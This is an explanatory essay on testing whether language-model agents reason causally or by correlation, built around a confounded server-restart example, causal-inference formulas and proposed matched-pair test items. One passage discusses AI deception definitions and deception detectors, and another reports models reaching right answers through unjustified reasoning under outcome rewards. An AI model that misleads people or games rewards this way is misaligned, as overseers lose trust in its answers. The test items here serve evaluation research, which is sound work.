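# Testing whether language-model agents act on causal or correlational world models

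## What is the difference between acting on a correlation and acting on a cause?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it reads observations, issues actions and sees their results. Developers use these agents for software, computer systems and research work. In this work, an agent has to choose between actions, and much of its evidence is a record of earlier choices and their outcomes. The record shows which actions were associated with good outcomes, but it may not be enough to determine whether the actions caused them.

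An agent acts on a correlation when it chooses the action that accompanied good outcomes in its data, and on a cause when it chooses the action that would bring about a good outcome. In many situations both lead to the same action, so an observer could not tell which the agent was acting on. In others they lead to opposite actions. The theory of causal inference, much of which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, gives the conditions under which that happens.

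### Observing and intervening

Observational data come from a system whose variables nobody set from outside for the sake of the test. Hospital files and server logs are usually observational. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. A barometer shows why observing and intervening need separate notation. A low reading is a good sign that rain is coming, so the probability of rain given a low reading, P(rain | low), is high. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather, so P(rain | do(low)) is the ordinary probability of rain.

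Air pressure links the needle to the rain. It is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate whether or not one affects the other. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Here, arrows run from pressure to the needle and from pressure to the rain, but no arrow connects the needle and the rain. An intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable it sets.

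*Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language-model agent working as a science assistant. The agent knows that A causes both B and C, and has to find out whether B affects C. A correlation between B and C in observational data doesn't show that B affects C, since A would produce one anyway. If the agent then learns that somebody intervened to set B and that B and C were still correlated, it can conclude that B affects C, because the intervention removed A's influence on B.

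### A worked example: restarting servers

Suppose that an agent takes over the care of a large group of servers. When a server develops a fault, the agent can restart it or leave it alone, and the only thing that counts is whether the server recovers. (A restart costs nothing.) Until now engineers made the decision. They could see how bad a fault was, and they restarted 90% of the servers with severe faults and 10% of those with mild ones. Half the faults were severe. A log of 1,000 faults then looks like this:

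| Fault | Engineers' action | Servers | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Restart | 450 | 225 | 0.5 |
| Severe | No restart | 50 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Mild | Restart | 50 | 45 | 0.9 |
| Mild | No restart | 450 | 315 | 0.7 |

Restarting a server raises the recovery rate by 0.2 within each kind of fault, but the overall averages make restarting look harmful. The engineers restarted 500 servers, of which 270 recovered, a rate of 0.54. They left another 500 alone, of which 330 recovered, a rate of 0.66. If the agent restarted all 1,000 servers, 250 of the 500 severe cases and 450 of the 500 mild ones would recover, a rate of 0.70. If it restarted none, 150 severe and 350 mild cases would recover, a rate of 0.50.

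A correlation-follower is a policy that picks the action with the best average outcome in the observational data. Here that average is 0.66 without a restart and 0.54 with one, so the policy never restarts a server. Its regret, the expected outcome of the best available action minus that of the chosen one, is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Its expected outcome of 0.50 is also lower than the 0.66 recorded in the log for the same action, and lower than the result of the engineers it replaced, who restarted some servers but not others and brought back 600 in 1,000.

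The reversal comes entirely from which servers the engineers restarted. Nine in ten of the restarted servers had severe faults, and nine in ten of the others had mild ones, so the two averages mostly compare severe faults with mild ones. If the engineers had mostly restarted servers with mild faults, the averages would have been 0.86 with a restart and 0.34 without. The correlation would then have exaggerated the benefit of restarting, but a correlation-follower would have restarted every server and had zero regret.

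Such reversals occur in real data. *Causal Confirmation Measures* discusses data on two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A succeeded in 78% of cases and treatment B in 83%, but A did better both among patients with small stones and among those with large ones. Stone size was the confounder, and adjusting for it put A ahead overall. Researchers who study the effects of medicines call the pattern in the server log confounding by indication. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* describes this as the case where the reason for prescribing a drug, such as the severity of the disease, is associated with the outcome.

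### The adjustment formula

Write X for the restart, Y for recovery and Z for the severity of the fault. The rate that the log shows for an action is an average over the kinds of fault, weighted by how common each kind was among the servers that received that action:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z | X = x)

The rate that would follow from taking the action everywhere uses the same recovery rates and weights them by how common each kind of fault is overall:

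P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

The second line is the adjustment formula. For a restart, the first line gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.54, and the second gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70. The two lines differ only in the last factor. Experimenters randomise to avoid this difference. If the engineers had tossed a coin for each server, the mix of severity would have been the same in both groups, so the two lines would have agreed and the log's averages would have been safe to act on.

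The formula lets an agent compute the effect of an intervention that nobody has carried out, but only for a suitable Z. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* states that the formula holds when Z contains all the direct causes of X. The example meets this condition because the engineers looked only at severity. The back-door criterion is a more general condition. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* gives a version in which Z must contain nothing that X affects and must block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X, such as X ← Z → Y. Blocking a path means that no correlation passes along it once Z is held fixed.

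The requirement that X must not affect Z is easy to overlook, but violating it can reverse the right decision, even with the same 1,000 rows. Suppose the engineers had restarted servers at random, and the column read as "severe" or "mild" had recorded whether the server's memory cache was empty ten minutes after the decision. A restart leaves the cache empty in 90% of cases, and a server with an empty cache is less likely to recover. The numbers in the table are unchanged, but restarting now lowers recovery from 0.66 to 0.54. The correlation-follower is right, and an agent that applied the adjustment formula would restart every server and reduce the recovery rate by 0.12. More rows would not show which causal story is true. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, makes the same point about a graph in which Z affects both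 X and Y and X affects Y. He notes that the graph's assumptions have no testable implications in the data, so the answer rests entirely on those assumptions. The knowledge that severity comes before the restart must therefore come from outside the table. Matched pairs rely on this by giving two test items the same data but different causal stories.

The data can also mislead in a simpler way, by making the worse treatment look better. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic with two treatments. Each patient has an age score u, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to everyone with a score of 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if u is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if u is below 0.4 − η, where η is between 0 and 0.4. With η = 0.1, none of the patients on treatment 0 recover,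 compared with 37.5% of those on treatment 1. But if everyone received treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if everyone received treatment 1.

This is the same reversal as in the server example, but here adjusting for age would not correct it even if the records included age. No younger patient ever received treatment 0, so the records can't be used to estimate how younger patients would do on it. The calculation is possible with the server log because the engineers made exceptions, leaving 50 severe cases alone and restarting 50 mild ones. An agent in the clinic would need outside knowledge of the treatments, or a trial.

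### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

A causal graph states which variables affect which. A structural causal model is a causal graph with an equation for each variable and probabilities for the outside influences, meaning everything that the model leaves unexplained. The server example needs three equations. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and let each variable take the value 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

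- Z = 1 (the fault is severe) if u₁ < 0.5
- X = 1 (the engineers restart) if u₂ < 0.1 + 0.8 Z
- Y = 1 (the server recovers) if u₃ < 0.7 − 0.4 Z + 0.2 X

Running the equations in order many times generates the log. An intervention replaces the second equation with X = 1 or X = 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, which gives recovery rates of 0.70 and 0.50 respectively. An agent that takes over the restarts makes the same change in the physical system, because its decision rule replaces the engineers' rule and the rest of the system stays the same.

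Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another, such as how likely a server is to recover given that the engineers restarted it. We can read the answer, 0.54, directly from the data. The second, intervention, concerns what happens if we act, such as how likely recovery is if we restart every server. Pearl's examples include taking an aspirin for a headache and doubling a price. He points out that past sales alone cannot tell us the effect of doubling the price, because customers may react differently than they did when the price rose before. The third, the counterfactual, looks back at a particular case. If a server with a severe fault recovered after we restarted it, would it have recovered without the restart? Information from one level can answer questions at that level and below, but never above it. Pearl holds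 that passive observations cannot yield interventional answers "regardless of how big the data". The adjustment formula can yield them only because it uses a causal graph as well as the data.

The counterfactual about the server shows why the third level needs the equations as well as the graph. Under the equations above, a severe case recovers with a restart if u₃ is below 0.5 and without one if u₃ is below 0.3. Three in five of the severe cases that recovered after a restart would therefore have recovered anyway. Suppose the rule were different, and severe cases without a restart recovered when u₃ was above 0.7. Their recovery rate would still be 0.3, and every observation and experiment on restarts would give the same results, but none of the severe cases that recovered after a restart would have recovered without it. This difference doesn't matter when choosing whether to restart the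 next server, because that choice requires only the second level. Most of what separates a correlation-follower from a causal agent therefore lies between the first level and the second.

### The model an agent acts on

So far the causal model has described the servers. A subjective causal model is the one an agent's choices are said to rest on, and it may differ from the true one. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) makes this idea precise, starting from a decision maker's preferences between interventions, such as a central bank's preferences between interest rates. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a causal model, a set of probabilities for the outside influences and a scale of value for outcomes such that the decision maker prefers one intervention to another exactly when its expected value is higher. In the example, this causal model represents how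 the bank believes unemployment responds to interest rates, and the bank may be wrong.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make the same distinction for AI systems, using one structural causal model for the environment and another for the system's picture of it. They call a system grounded when the two models match on the effects of every decision open to it. They add that the inner model is a mathematical representation that tracks behaviour and implies nothing about how the system is built. The phrase "said to rest on" in the definition allows for the same caution, since one can attribute a subjective causal model to an agent without finding anything inside it that looks like a graph.

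An agent with a wrong subjective causal model can behave the same way as an agent with no causal model. Suppose an agent's model of the servers contains an arrow from restart to recovery but no confounder. Fitted to the log, the model predicts a recovery probability of 0.54 with a restart and 0.66 without, so the agent restarts no servers. On this task, an agent that follows correlations without reasoning about causes makes the same choice, with the same regret. A single bad choice therefore shows that the agent did not act on the true causal model, but it does not show whether the agent acted on a different causal model or on none.

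### Why the question matters

Several concepts used to judge AI systems, including intention and some definitions of deception, depend on whether the system acts on a causal model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it would make that action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were guaranteed anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If only the car's destruction were guaranteed, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Guaranteeing an outcome is an intervention, and the comparison takes place in the agent's subjective causal model, so the definition applies only to agents that act on such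 a model. Definitions of deception that include an intention to mislead raise the same difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that whether a behaviour counts as strategic deception depends on the deceiver's beliefs, which are hard to attribute to language models. *AI Deception* (2025) instead defines deception by its results, counting a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. An investigator can test for this without attributing a causal model to the sender, but the definition does not distinguish a system that misleads people in order to get something from one whose outputs merely have that effect.

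## Why might a model trained on text confuse the two?

A language model learns mostly from text that it had no part in producing. Training makes the model assign a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. This favors any pattern that helps prediction, whether or not one event causes the other. If reports of a low barometer often come before reports of rain, the model learns to predict rain after a low reading. Learning that moving the barometer's needle won't change the weather would not improve this prediction.

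### Different graphs behind the same data

As with the server log, even unlimited observational data may not determine the causal graph. Any joint distribution of two variables factors in both directions, P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y), so a graph in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X can fit equally well. With three variables, the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃ both imply that V₁ and V₃ are independent conditional on V₂. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. But setting V₁ from outside can change V₃ only in the chain, so an agent whose goal is to change V₃ needs the correct graph.

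Language models nevertheless answer many causal questions correctly. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is possible because text contains causal conclusions as well as data. For example, somebody measured temperatures at different altitudes, worked out that altitude affects temperature, and wrote it in an encyclopedia. A model trained on the encyclopedia can learn that conclusion without seeing the measurements.

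"Causal Parrots" defines a meta SCM as a structural causal model whose observational data answer interventional questions about another structural causal model. Its example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which national wealth plausibly explains. Suppose wealth and two other influences are independent coin tosses. Chocolate consumption is high if the wealth coin and a second coin both land heads, and the number of laureates is high if the wealth coin and a third coin do. Half of the countries with high chocolate consumption then have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making every country eat more chocolate would leave the overall share at a quarter. A table of chocolate consumption and laureates by country doesn't reveal this. A sentence stating that wealth drives both variables supplies the missing causal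 graph, and a language model learns to predict that sentence like any other text.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when a model answers a causal question correctly, it is only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error. They therefore call such models "causal parrots". Proving the conjecture would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the training text, showing that these facts are the best answers by the training objective, and showing that models give them. They consider the first two steps arguably infeasible and tested only the third, on models from 2023 and earlier.

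One of their results fits the conjecture poorly. After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-4 correctly answered every question about short causal chains between invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Its training text is unlikely to have contained those facts. One could reply that the model had learned the pattern "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" from text. But if general patterns count as recited facts, the conjecture is compatible with a good deal of correct reasoning about systems that no text describes.

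### Can training on static data break the tie?

Several papers from 2026 argue that the training itself is the obstacle. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Chang, 2026) states that a model trained to predict observational text cannot reliably compute the effects of interventions "for causal structures not explicitly represented" in that text. This leaves open the possibility that a model could do so for causal structures the text does represent explicitly. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) argues more cautiously that text is a partial trace of what happens in the world. Different states of the world can produce the same text, so more text may not settle which state produced it. The paper adds that a model built to predict how states change under actions can also learn spurious correlations if all its data are passive, so the problem is not specific to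 language models.

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, offer a theorem. It assumes lazy training, an idealisation in which training barely changes the features a network computes and in effect only reweights them. The score of an answer is then ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is the answer's feature vector and w is a vector of weights with length at most B. Let κ be the greatest length of a feature vector, and let the right and wrong answers have feature vectors with a similarity of at least 1 − δ. Their scores can then differ by at most

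Bκ√(2δ).

Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks like 1/d² as the number of variables d grows, because the competing answers share more of their text. The gap between the scores then shrinks like 1/d. They apply the result to supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and learning from examples in a prompt.

The theorem's bound need not hold if training changes the features or the weights can grow. The only fact about causation the proof uses is that the competing answers look alike, so it would apply equally to a long sum in which one digit decides the result. The paper's illustration also wrongly presents the chain and the fork as not Markov equivalent. They are equivalent, so no amount of observational data could separate them under any training method.

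One proposed workaround keeps the language model frozen and asks it yes-or-no questions, such as whether V₃ changes when somebody sets V₁. A program outside the model uses the answers, rather than results from actually setting V₁, to update probabilities over candidate graphs. The method's guarantee assumes that the model answers these questions correctly more than half the time, so for it to hold, the model must already have learned something about interventions from text.

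### When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

Acting creates a further problem, even for a model that predicts its training data perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an expert who opens one of two boxes, knowing which holds a prize and which holds a frog. In the expert's records, the opened box always contains the prize. A model that learns from these records but cannot see where the prize is will follow its predictions and pick a box at random. If it then treats its choice as though the expert had made it, it predicts a prize with certainty, when the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

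Their larger example is a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between several arms with unknown rates of reward. There are five arms, and one of them, θ, is best. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows θ pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. The model has to imitate the expert without knowing θ, starting with a probability of 0.2 for each arm. After an action a and an outcome o, it can update these probabilities in two ways:

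- Action as observation: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- Action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The two calculations differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen that action. This factor belongs in the calculation only when the expert acts, because the expert's choice carries information about θ and the model's own choice does not.

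Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. If it treats the pull as an observation, the weight for arm 3 being best is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030, and the weight for each other arm is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the weights are 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. Dividing each weight by the total gives:

| After one unrewarded pull of arm 3 | Pull treated as observation | Pull treated as intervention |
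|---|---|---|
| Probability that arm 3 is best (was 0.20) | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Probability of pulling arm 3 next (was 0.20) | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Arm 3 has just failed, yet the model becomes more confident in it because it conditions on its own pull. Each pull multiplies the odds of that arm against any other by six, while a missing reward only divides them by three, so every unrewarded pull doubles the odds. The model can therefore grow more confident in a bad arm and keep pulling it.

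Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for twenty rounds, with arm 1 the best. When the model conditioned on its actions, one run settled on arm 1, another pulled arm 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and collected five rewards, and the third mostly pulled arm 2. When the model treated its actions as interventions, all three runs tried several arms and then pulled arm 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds. Three runs of each version are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

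A language model's actions are the words it generates, and θ is whatever the writers of its training text knew that the model can't see. In the server log, 90% of restarted servers had severe faults. Suppose an agent has learned to continue the engineers' records but can't see how bad a fault is. After restarting a server, it may act as though the fault is severe with probability 0.9. The probability should still be 0.5, because the agent's own restart is not evidence of how bad the fault is.

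The error is small when the observations already reveal θ. For example, if error messages show how bad the fault is, the agent's own restart adds almost nothing to what the model infers about it. For cases where the observations don't reveal θ, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert shows what they would have done at each step. A fixed set of expert records can't provide this. Once the model departs from the recorded action, the rest of the record no longer follows from what the model did, and another record that starts with the model's action may come from a case with a different θ. Adding more records doesn't help, because the hidden θ affects all of them.

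### Text also reports experiments

Much training text describes people intervening, although the arguments so far treat it as observational. Scientific papers report what happened when researchers changed something, and debugging threads report what happened after each attempted fix. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that experimental data remain experimental when somebody reads about them later. A learner could pick up from such reports a general strategy of experimenting first and then acting on the results. It would not need to know a new system's causal graph in advance, because its own experiments would reveal it.

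They tested this on small neural networks that learned only by imitating an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph and new effect strengths. The expert set each variable in turn, watched the others, and then chose the intervention that would best achieve a goal, such as making E as large as possible. In the training episodes D never affected E, even indirectly, although confounders could make the two correlate. In the test episodes D was the strongest influence on E, and the networks had to discover this through their own experiments.

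The networks came close to the best possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues found that the networks' choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of the simpler rules tested, including two that used only correlations and one that repeated whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the networks also learned to experiment on the right five in combinations that were absent from training.

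This is good evidence against the strong claim that passive learners can only repeat causal facts they have seen. The networks never saw a case in which D affected E. The result doesn't refute Ortega and colleagues, though, because the expert here had no private knowledge. The expert worked out the graph from experiments whose results the learner could also see, and self-delusion does little harm in that situation.

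The language-model test used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The task was a text version of a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. One of these features determines which object earns a reward, but the player isn't told which. The player can change an object to make it unique in one feature and then check whether choosing it earns the reward. After several such trials, the player must pick the right object from a new set without changing anything. In the prompt's four worked examples, the deciding feature was always one of the same two, and in the test it was the third.

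Chinchilla succeeded on the third feature when the examples included explanations and written reasoning and it could write its own during the test. Without them, it handled new cases of the two familiar features to some extent but did not extend the strategy to the third. The researchers had also selected examples that produced good performance on the familiar features. The result therefore shows that a text-trained model can extend a strategy demonstrated in a carefully chosen prompt, but not that it would have thought of experimenting unprompted.

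Both results require the learner to intervene at test time. In follow-up experiments with the five-variable task, observing alone was not enough. A strategy of experimenting first doesn't help an agent that has only the engineers' log and can't restart any servers itself. Chinchilla also needed explanations, which helped the networks in a visual version of the game but weren't necessary in the five-variable task. In one experiment, the rewarded object had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the data could not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations provided information missing from the data, as the sentence about national wealth did for chocolate and Nobel prizes.

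### What reinforcement learning with tools changes

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. When this training involves running code or changing files, the model sees the effects of its own actions. Chang proves that such an action counts as an intervention if the agent's command alone determines the variable's value, regardless of its usual causes. An agent that restarts servers at random meets this condition, but one that restarts those with alarming error messages produces a log as confounded as the engineers', unless it keeps the messages and takes them into account.

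Reinforcement learning should also work against self-delusion. An agent that stays with a bad arm earns 0.25 per pull instead of 0.75, so training pushes it away from that habit.

Chang nevertheless argues that rewarding outcomes alone cannot separate a shortcut from causal reasoning. An agent that succeeds through a wrong causal model gets the same reward as one that understands the system, so training strengthens the wrong model and the mistake stays hidden until circumstances change. In the variant of the server example where the engineers mostly restarted mild cases, an agent that followed the correlation and one that knew the true causal graph would both restart every server and earn the same reward.

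The argument fails when the causal agent and the correlation-follower choose different actions during training and the reward depends on the effects of those actions. With the original log, the correlation-follower restarts no servers, so fewer recover and the causal agent earns more reward. Training on that reward might still teach only a habit of restarting servers, which requires no causal reasoning. The habit would fail only if restarting helped in some training tasks and harmed in others.

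Chang's experiments test existing models on 1,360 written scenarios in which the right answer is always "no". They don't train any models, so they don't measure how reward affects a model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 got 3.7% of the scenarios wrong, but a model inclined to reject causal claims would do well on this test however it reasoned.

Other work supports the point that a right answer can come with poor reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models whose performance in reinforcement learning quickly stopped improving reached correct answers through reasoning that did not justify them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers did not ensure that the written reasoning affected the answer. "Causally important" in that title means that the reasoning affects the model's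 answer, and reasoning that does so could still confuse correlation with causation in the problem itself.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured interventional reasoning in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. For each question, the models received a complete causal graph of ten yes-or-no variables with all its probabilities, and had to give a probability after an observation, after an intervention or in a counterfactual case. Most of the reward was for a final answer correct to about two decimal places, and the rest was for its format. A comparison group learned by supervised fine-tuning to answer without written reasoning.

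On questions about interventions, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning for the two larger models but not for the smallest. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, rarely calculated correctly before training, and afterwards it mostly stated an answer without calculating. Part of the advantage came from writing out the reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model did better on interventions with written reasoning and no extra training than after fine-tuning to answer directly.

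Reinforcement learning improved the reasoning itself in the larger models. Another language model, o4-mini, checked samples of the written solutions and found that training reduced derivation errors, which include treating an intervention as an observation. Its judgements agreed with a researcher's in 25 of 30 cases. The main analysis left out questions where the intervention or observation did not measurably change the answer, so a model could not get the rest right by ignoring it. But treating an intervention as an observation still gives the right answer to some of the remaining questions, for instance when the variable being set has no causes in the graph. Rewarding outcomes therefore penalises this confusion only when it changes the answer.

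The task was easier than an agent's in one important respect, because the models received the whole graph. When the graph is known, questions about interventions usually take less calculation than questions about observations. The models also didn't act or collect any data. Lu and colleagues therefore show that outcome rewards can improve how a model calculates the effect of an intervention, but they didn't test whether training with tools would make an agent look for a confounder that nobody had mentioned.

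## What must a test contain to tell the two apart?

A test can distinguish an agent that follows correlations from one that acts on causes only if the two would choose differently. The action a with the highest average outcome in the log, E[Y | X = a], must differ from the one with the highest average outcome if taken everywhere, E[Y | do(X = a)], and the difference must be too large to explain by chance variation in the log. In the variant of the server example where the engineers mostly restarted mild cases, both agents would restart every server, so a perfect score on such items would not show which kind of agent was tested.

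The test must also give the agent enough information to work out the effect. Suppose the server log had only two columns, action and recovery, and the agent knew nothing about how the engineers chose which servers to restart. Of the 500 servers they restarted, 270 recovered; of the 500 they left alone, 330 did. Nobody knows how each group would have done under the other action, so restarting all 1,000 could bring back anywhere from 270 to 770, and restarting none could bring back anywhere from 330 to 830. An agent that follows the averages may choose the worse action, but this isn't an error of causal reasoning, because no reasoning from this log could show which action is better.

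The missing information can be a description of how the engineers chose which servers to restart, or a chance to restart some at random and observe the results. An item that offers neither is still usable if the agent may answer that it can't tell, or ask for such a trial. If the agent has to pick an action, its choice mostly reflects what it already believed about restarts.

### A matched pair from the server log

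The 1,000-row server log can meet both requirements. Rename the severity column "status", write "high" for severe and "low" for mild, and leave every number as it was. The agent has to set one rule for future faults, restart all or restart none, and it reads one of two descriptions of the log:

- **Version A.** Status is the severity of the fault. The engineers recorded it before deciding and looked at nothing else when they chose which servers to restart.
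- **Version B.** The engineers tossed a coin for each server. Status is the server's load ten minutes after the decision, and a restart affects the load.

Version A is the original server example, so the agent should adjust for status and restart. Version B works like the case of the empty memory cache. Because of the coin, the agent can safely act on the plain averages, so it should leave the servers alone. Restarting does harm in version B even though the recovery rate of restarted servers was 0.2 higher at each level of load. A restart raises the share of servers with high load from 10% to 90%, and the recovery rate is 0.4 lower at high load, so the total effect is 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.12.

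| Policy | Version A | Version B | Items right | Pairs right | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation-follower | No restart | No restart | Half | None | 0.10 |
| Always adjusts for status | Restart | Restart | Half | None | 0.06 |
| Chooses at random | Either | Either | Half | A quarter | 0.08 |
| Causal agent | Restart | No restart | All | All | 0 |

A pair counts as right only if the agent gets both versions right. This scoring limits how well a policy that ignores the description can do. Such a policy restarts with the same probability p in both versions, because only the description differs. It is right with probability p in version A and 1 − p in version B, so on average it gets half the items right whatever p is. If its two choices are independent, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. Average regret is less useful here. It ranks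 the policy that always adjusts above the random chooser only because the mistake it makes happens to add less regret than the opposite mistake.

An agent can still get one pair right without using the log, by following a rule such as "restart if the engineers went by severity, don't if they tossed a coin". Exchanging the labels "restart" and "no restart" in every row catches this, because the right choice is then to leave the servers alone in version A and restart them in version B. The rule fails both new items, and so does any agent that has memorised which action goes with which description. Only an agent that combines the description with the data gets all four items right.

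An agent might also have learned to use plain averages whenever the word "coin" appears. To test for this, another version of the description can include a coin flip that determined something irrelevant, such as which of two engineers typed up the record, while severity still determined the restarts. Guessing is easier to rule out, because an agent that guessed independently on every item would get five pairs in a row right about once in 1,024 attempts.

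### Seeing and doing in people

Psychologists used this method on people long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) gave 48 students the same list of 20 chimpanzees, with each animal's levels of three invented blood substances, sonin, pixin and xanthan. Half the students read that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan, and the other half read that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. Each group also saw a diagram of its causal story.

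In those cases, eight of the ten animals with high sonin also had high xanthan, compared with two of the ten with normal sonin. Each student then imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have high xanthan. In two questions, a doctor merely found that the animals' sonin was high or normal, while in the other two, someone had raised or lowered it. If sonin starts the chain, raising it should raise xanthan, but if pixin causes both, changing sonin should leave the number of animals with high xanthan at the usual 10 in 20.

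| Causal story | Sonin found high | Sonin found normal | Sonin raised | Sonin lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixin causes both | 14.8 (16) | 3.3 (4) | 9.0 (10) | 6.3 (10) |
| Sonin → pixin → xanthan | 13.7 (16) | 3.1 (4) | 14.0 (16) | 3.1 (4) |

The table gives the average estimates, with the correct answers in brackets. Under the common-cause story, the students' estimates for high and low sonin differed by 11.5 animals for observations and 2.75 for interventions. Under the chain story, they differed by about 11 for both. The chain result shows that the students narrowed this difference only when the causal story required it, rather than whenever a question mentioned an intervention.

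An earlier experiment in the same paper, with five substances, tested a prediction that differed more from the data. Every animal in the list had high levels of all five substances or of none, so the last substance was high in every animal with high histamine and in no others. Under one causal story, artificially raising histamine should leave the last substance high in half the animals, or 10 of 20. The students' average estimate was 8.5.

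Someone could have answered "about half" without using the list, so Waldmann and Hagmayer also varied the data while keeping the causal story fixed. Thirty-two students read that a bacterium gives dogs both stomach trouble and antibodies. In one list 16 of 20 dogs were infected, and in the other only 4 were. Giving a dog stomach trouble artificially shouldn't affect its antibodies, so the correct answers were 15 and 5 dogs with antibodies. The students' averages were 13.3 and 8.3, so they used the numbers as well as the story but didn't adjust their estimates enough. This is the same check as exchanging the labels in the server log.

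The experiments are good evidence that people as a group distinguish seeing from doing, but they don't show how many individuals do so reliably. In the sonin experiment, the estimates averaged 9.0 with a standard deviation of 5.9. If half the students had answered 3 and half 15, the average and standard deviation would have been almost the same, with nobody near the correct answer of 10. Each student also read only one of the two stories, so the researchers couldn't score any student on both. Waldmann and Hagmayer acknowledge that some participants may have confused interventions with observations.

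The students were predicting the results of other people's interventions. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) extend the idea to a person's own choices, arguing that choosing is itself an intervention, so the chosen action is no longer a sign of whatever normally causes it. *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* reports four experiments in which the same researchers tested this. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure behind a scenario, not the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices much like interventions. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss exceptions such as self-deception, where a person may choose an action because it would be a good sign.

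### The dispute over rats

Researchers can't describe a causal structure to rats, so they have to convey it through the order of events. Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, claimed that rats can predict the results of interventions after only observing, and that the associative theories of the time could not explain this. Their procedure, described in *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006), began with six days of training. On some trials a tone followed a light, and on others sugar water followed the light. If the rats thought the light caused both, a tone would signal that the light had come on and that sugar water was due.

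For the test, the researchers put a lever in the chamber. When one rat pressed it, the tone played both there and in the chamber of a second rat, whose own lever did nothing. Both rats heard the same tones at the same times, but only one produced them. A rat that reasons causally should discount a tone it made itself and check the feeder less often. The rats that produced the tone did poke their noses into the feeder less than the rats that only heard it. This difference did not appear with another sound, which had always come together with food. The analysis covered 23 of the original 32 rats.

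A second experiment came closer to a matched pair. A common-cause group of rats learned that the light precedes both the tone and the food, and a chain group learned that the tone precedes the light, which precedes the food. Producing the tone should reduce the expectation of food only in the common-cause group. While the tone was playing, the effect of producing it did not differ reliably between the groups. The predicted pattern appeared between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended, when the chain group should have expected food.

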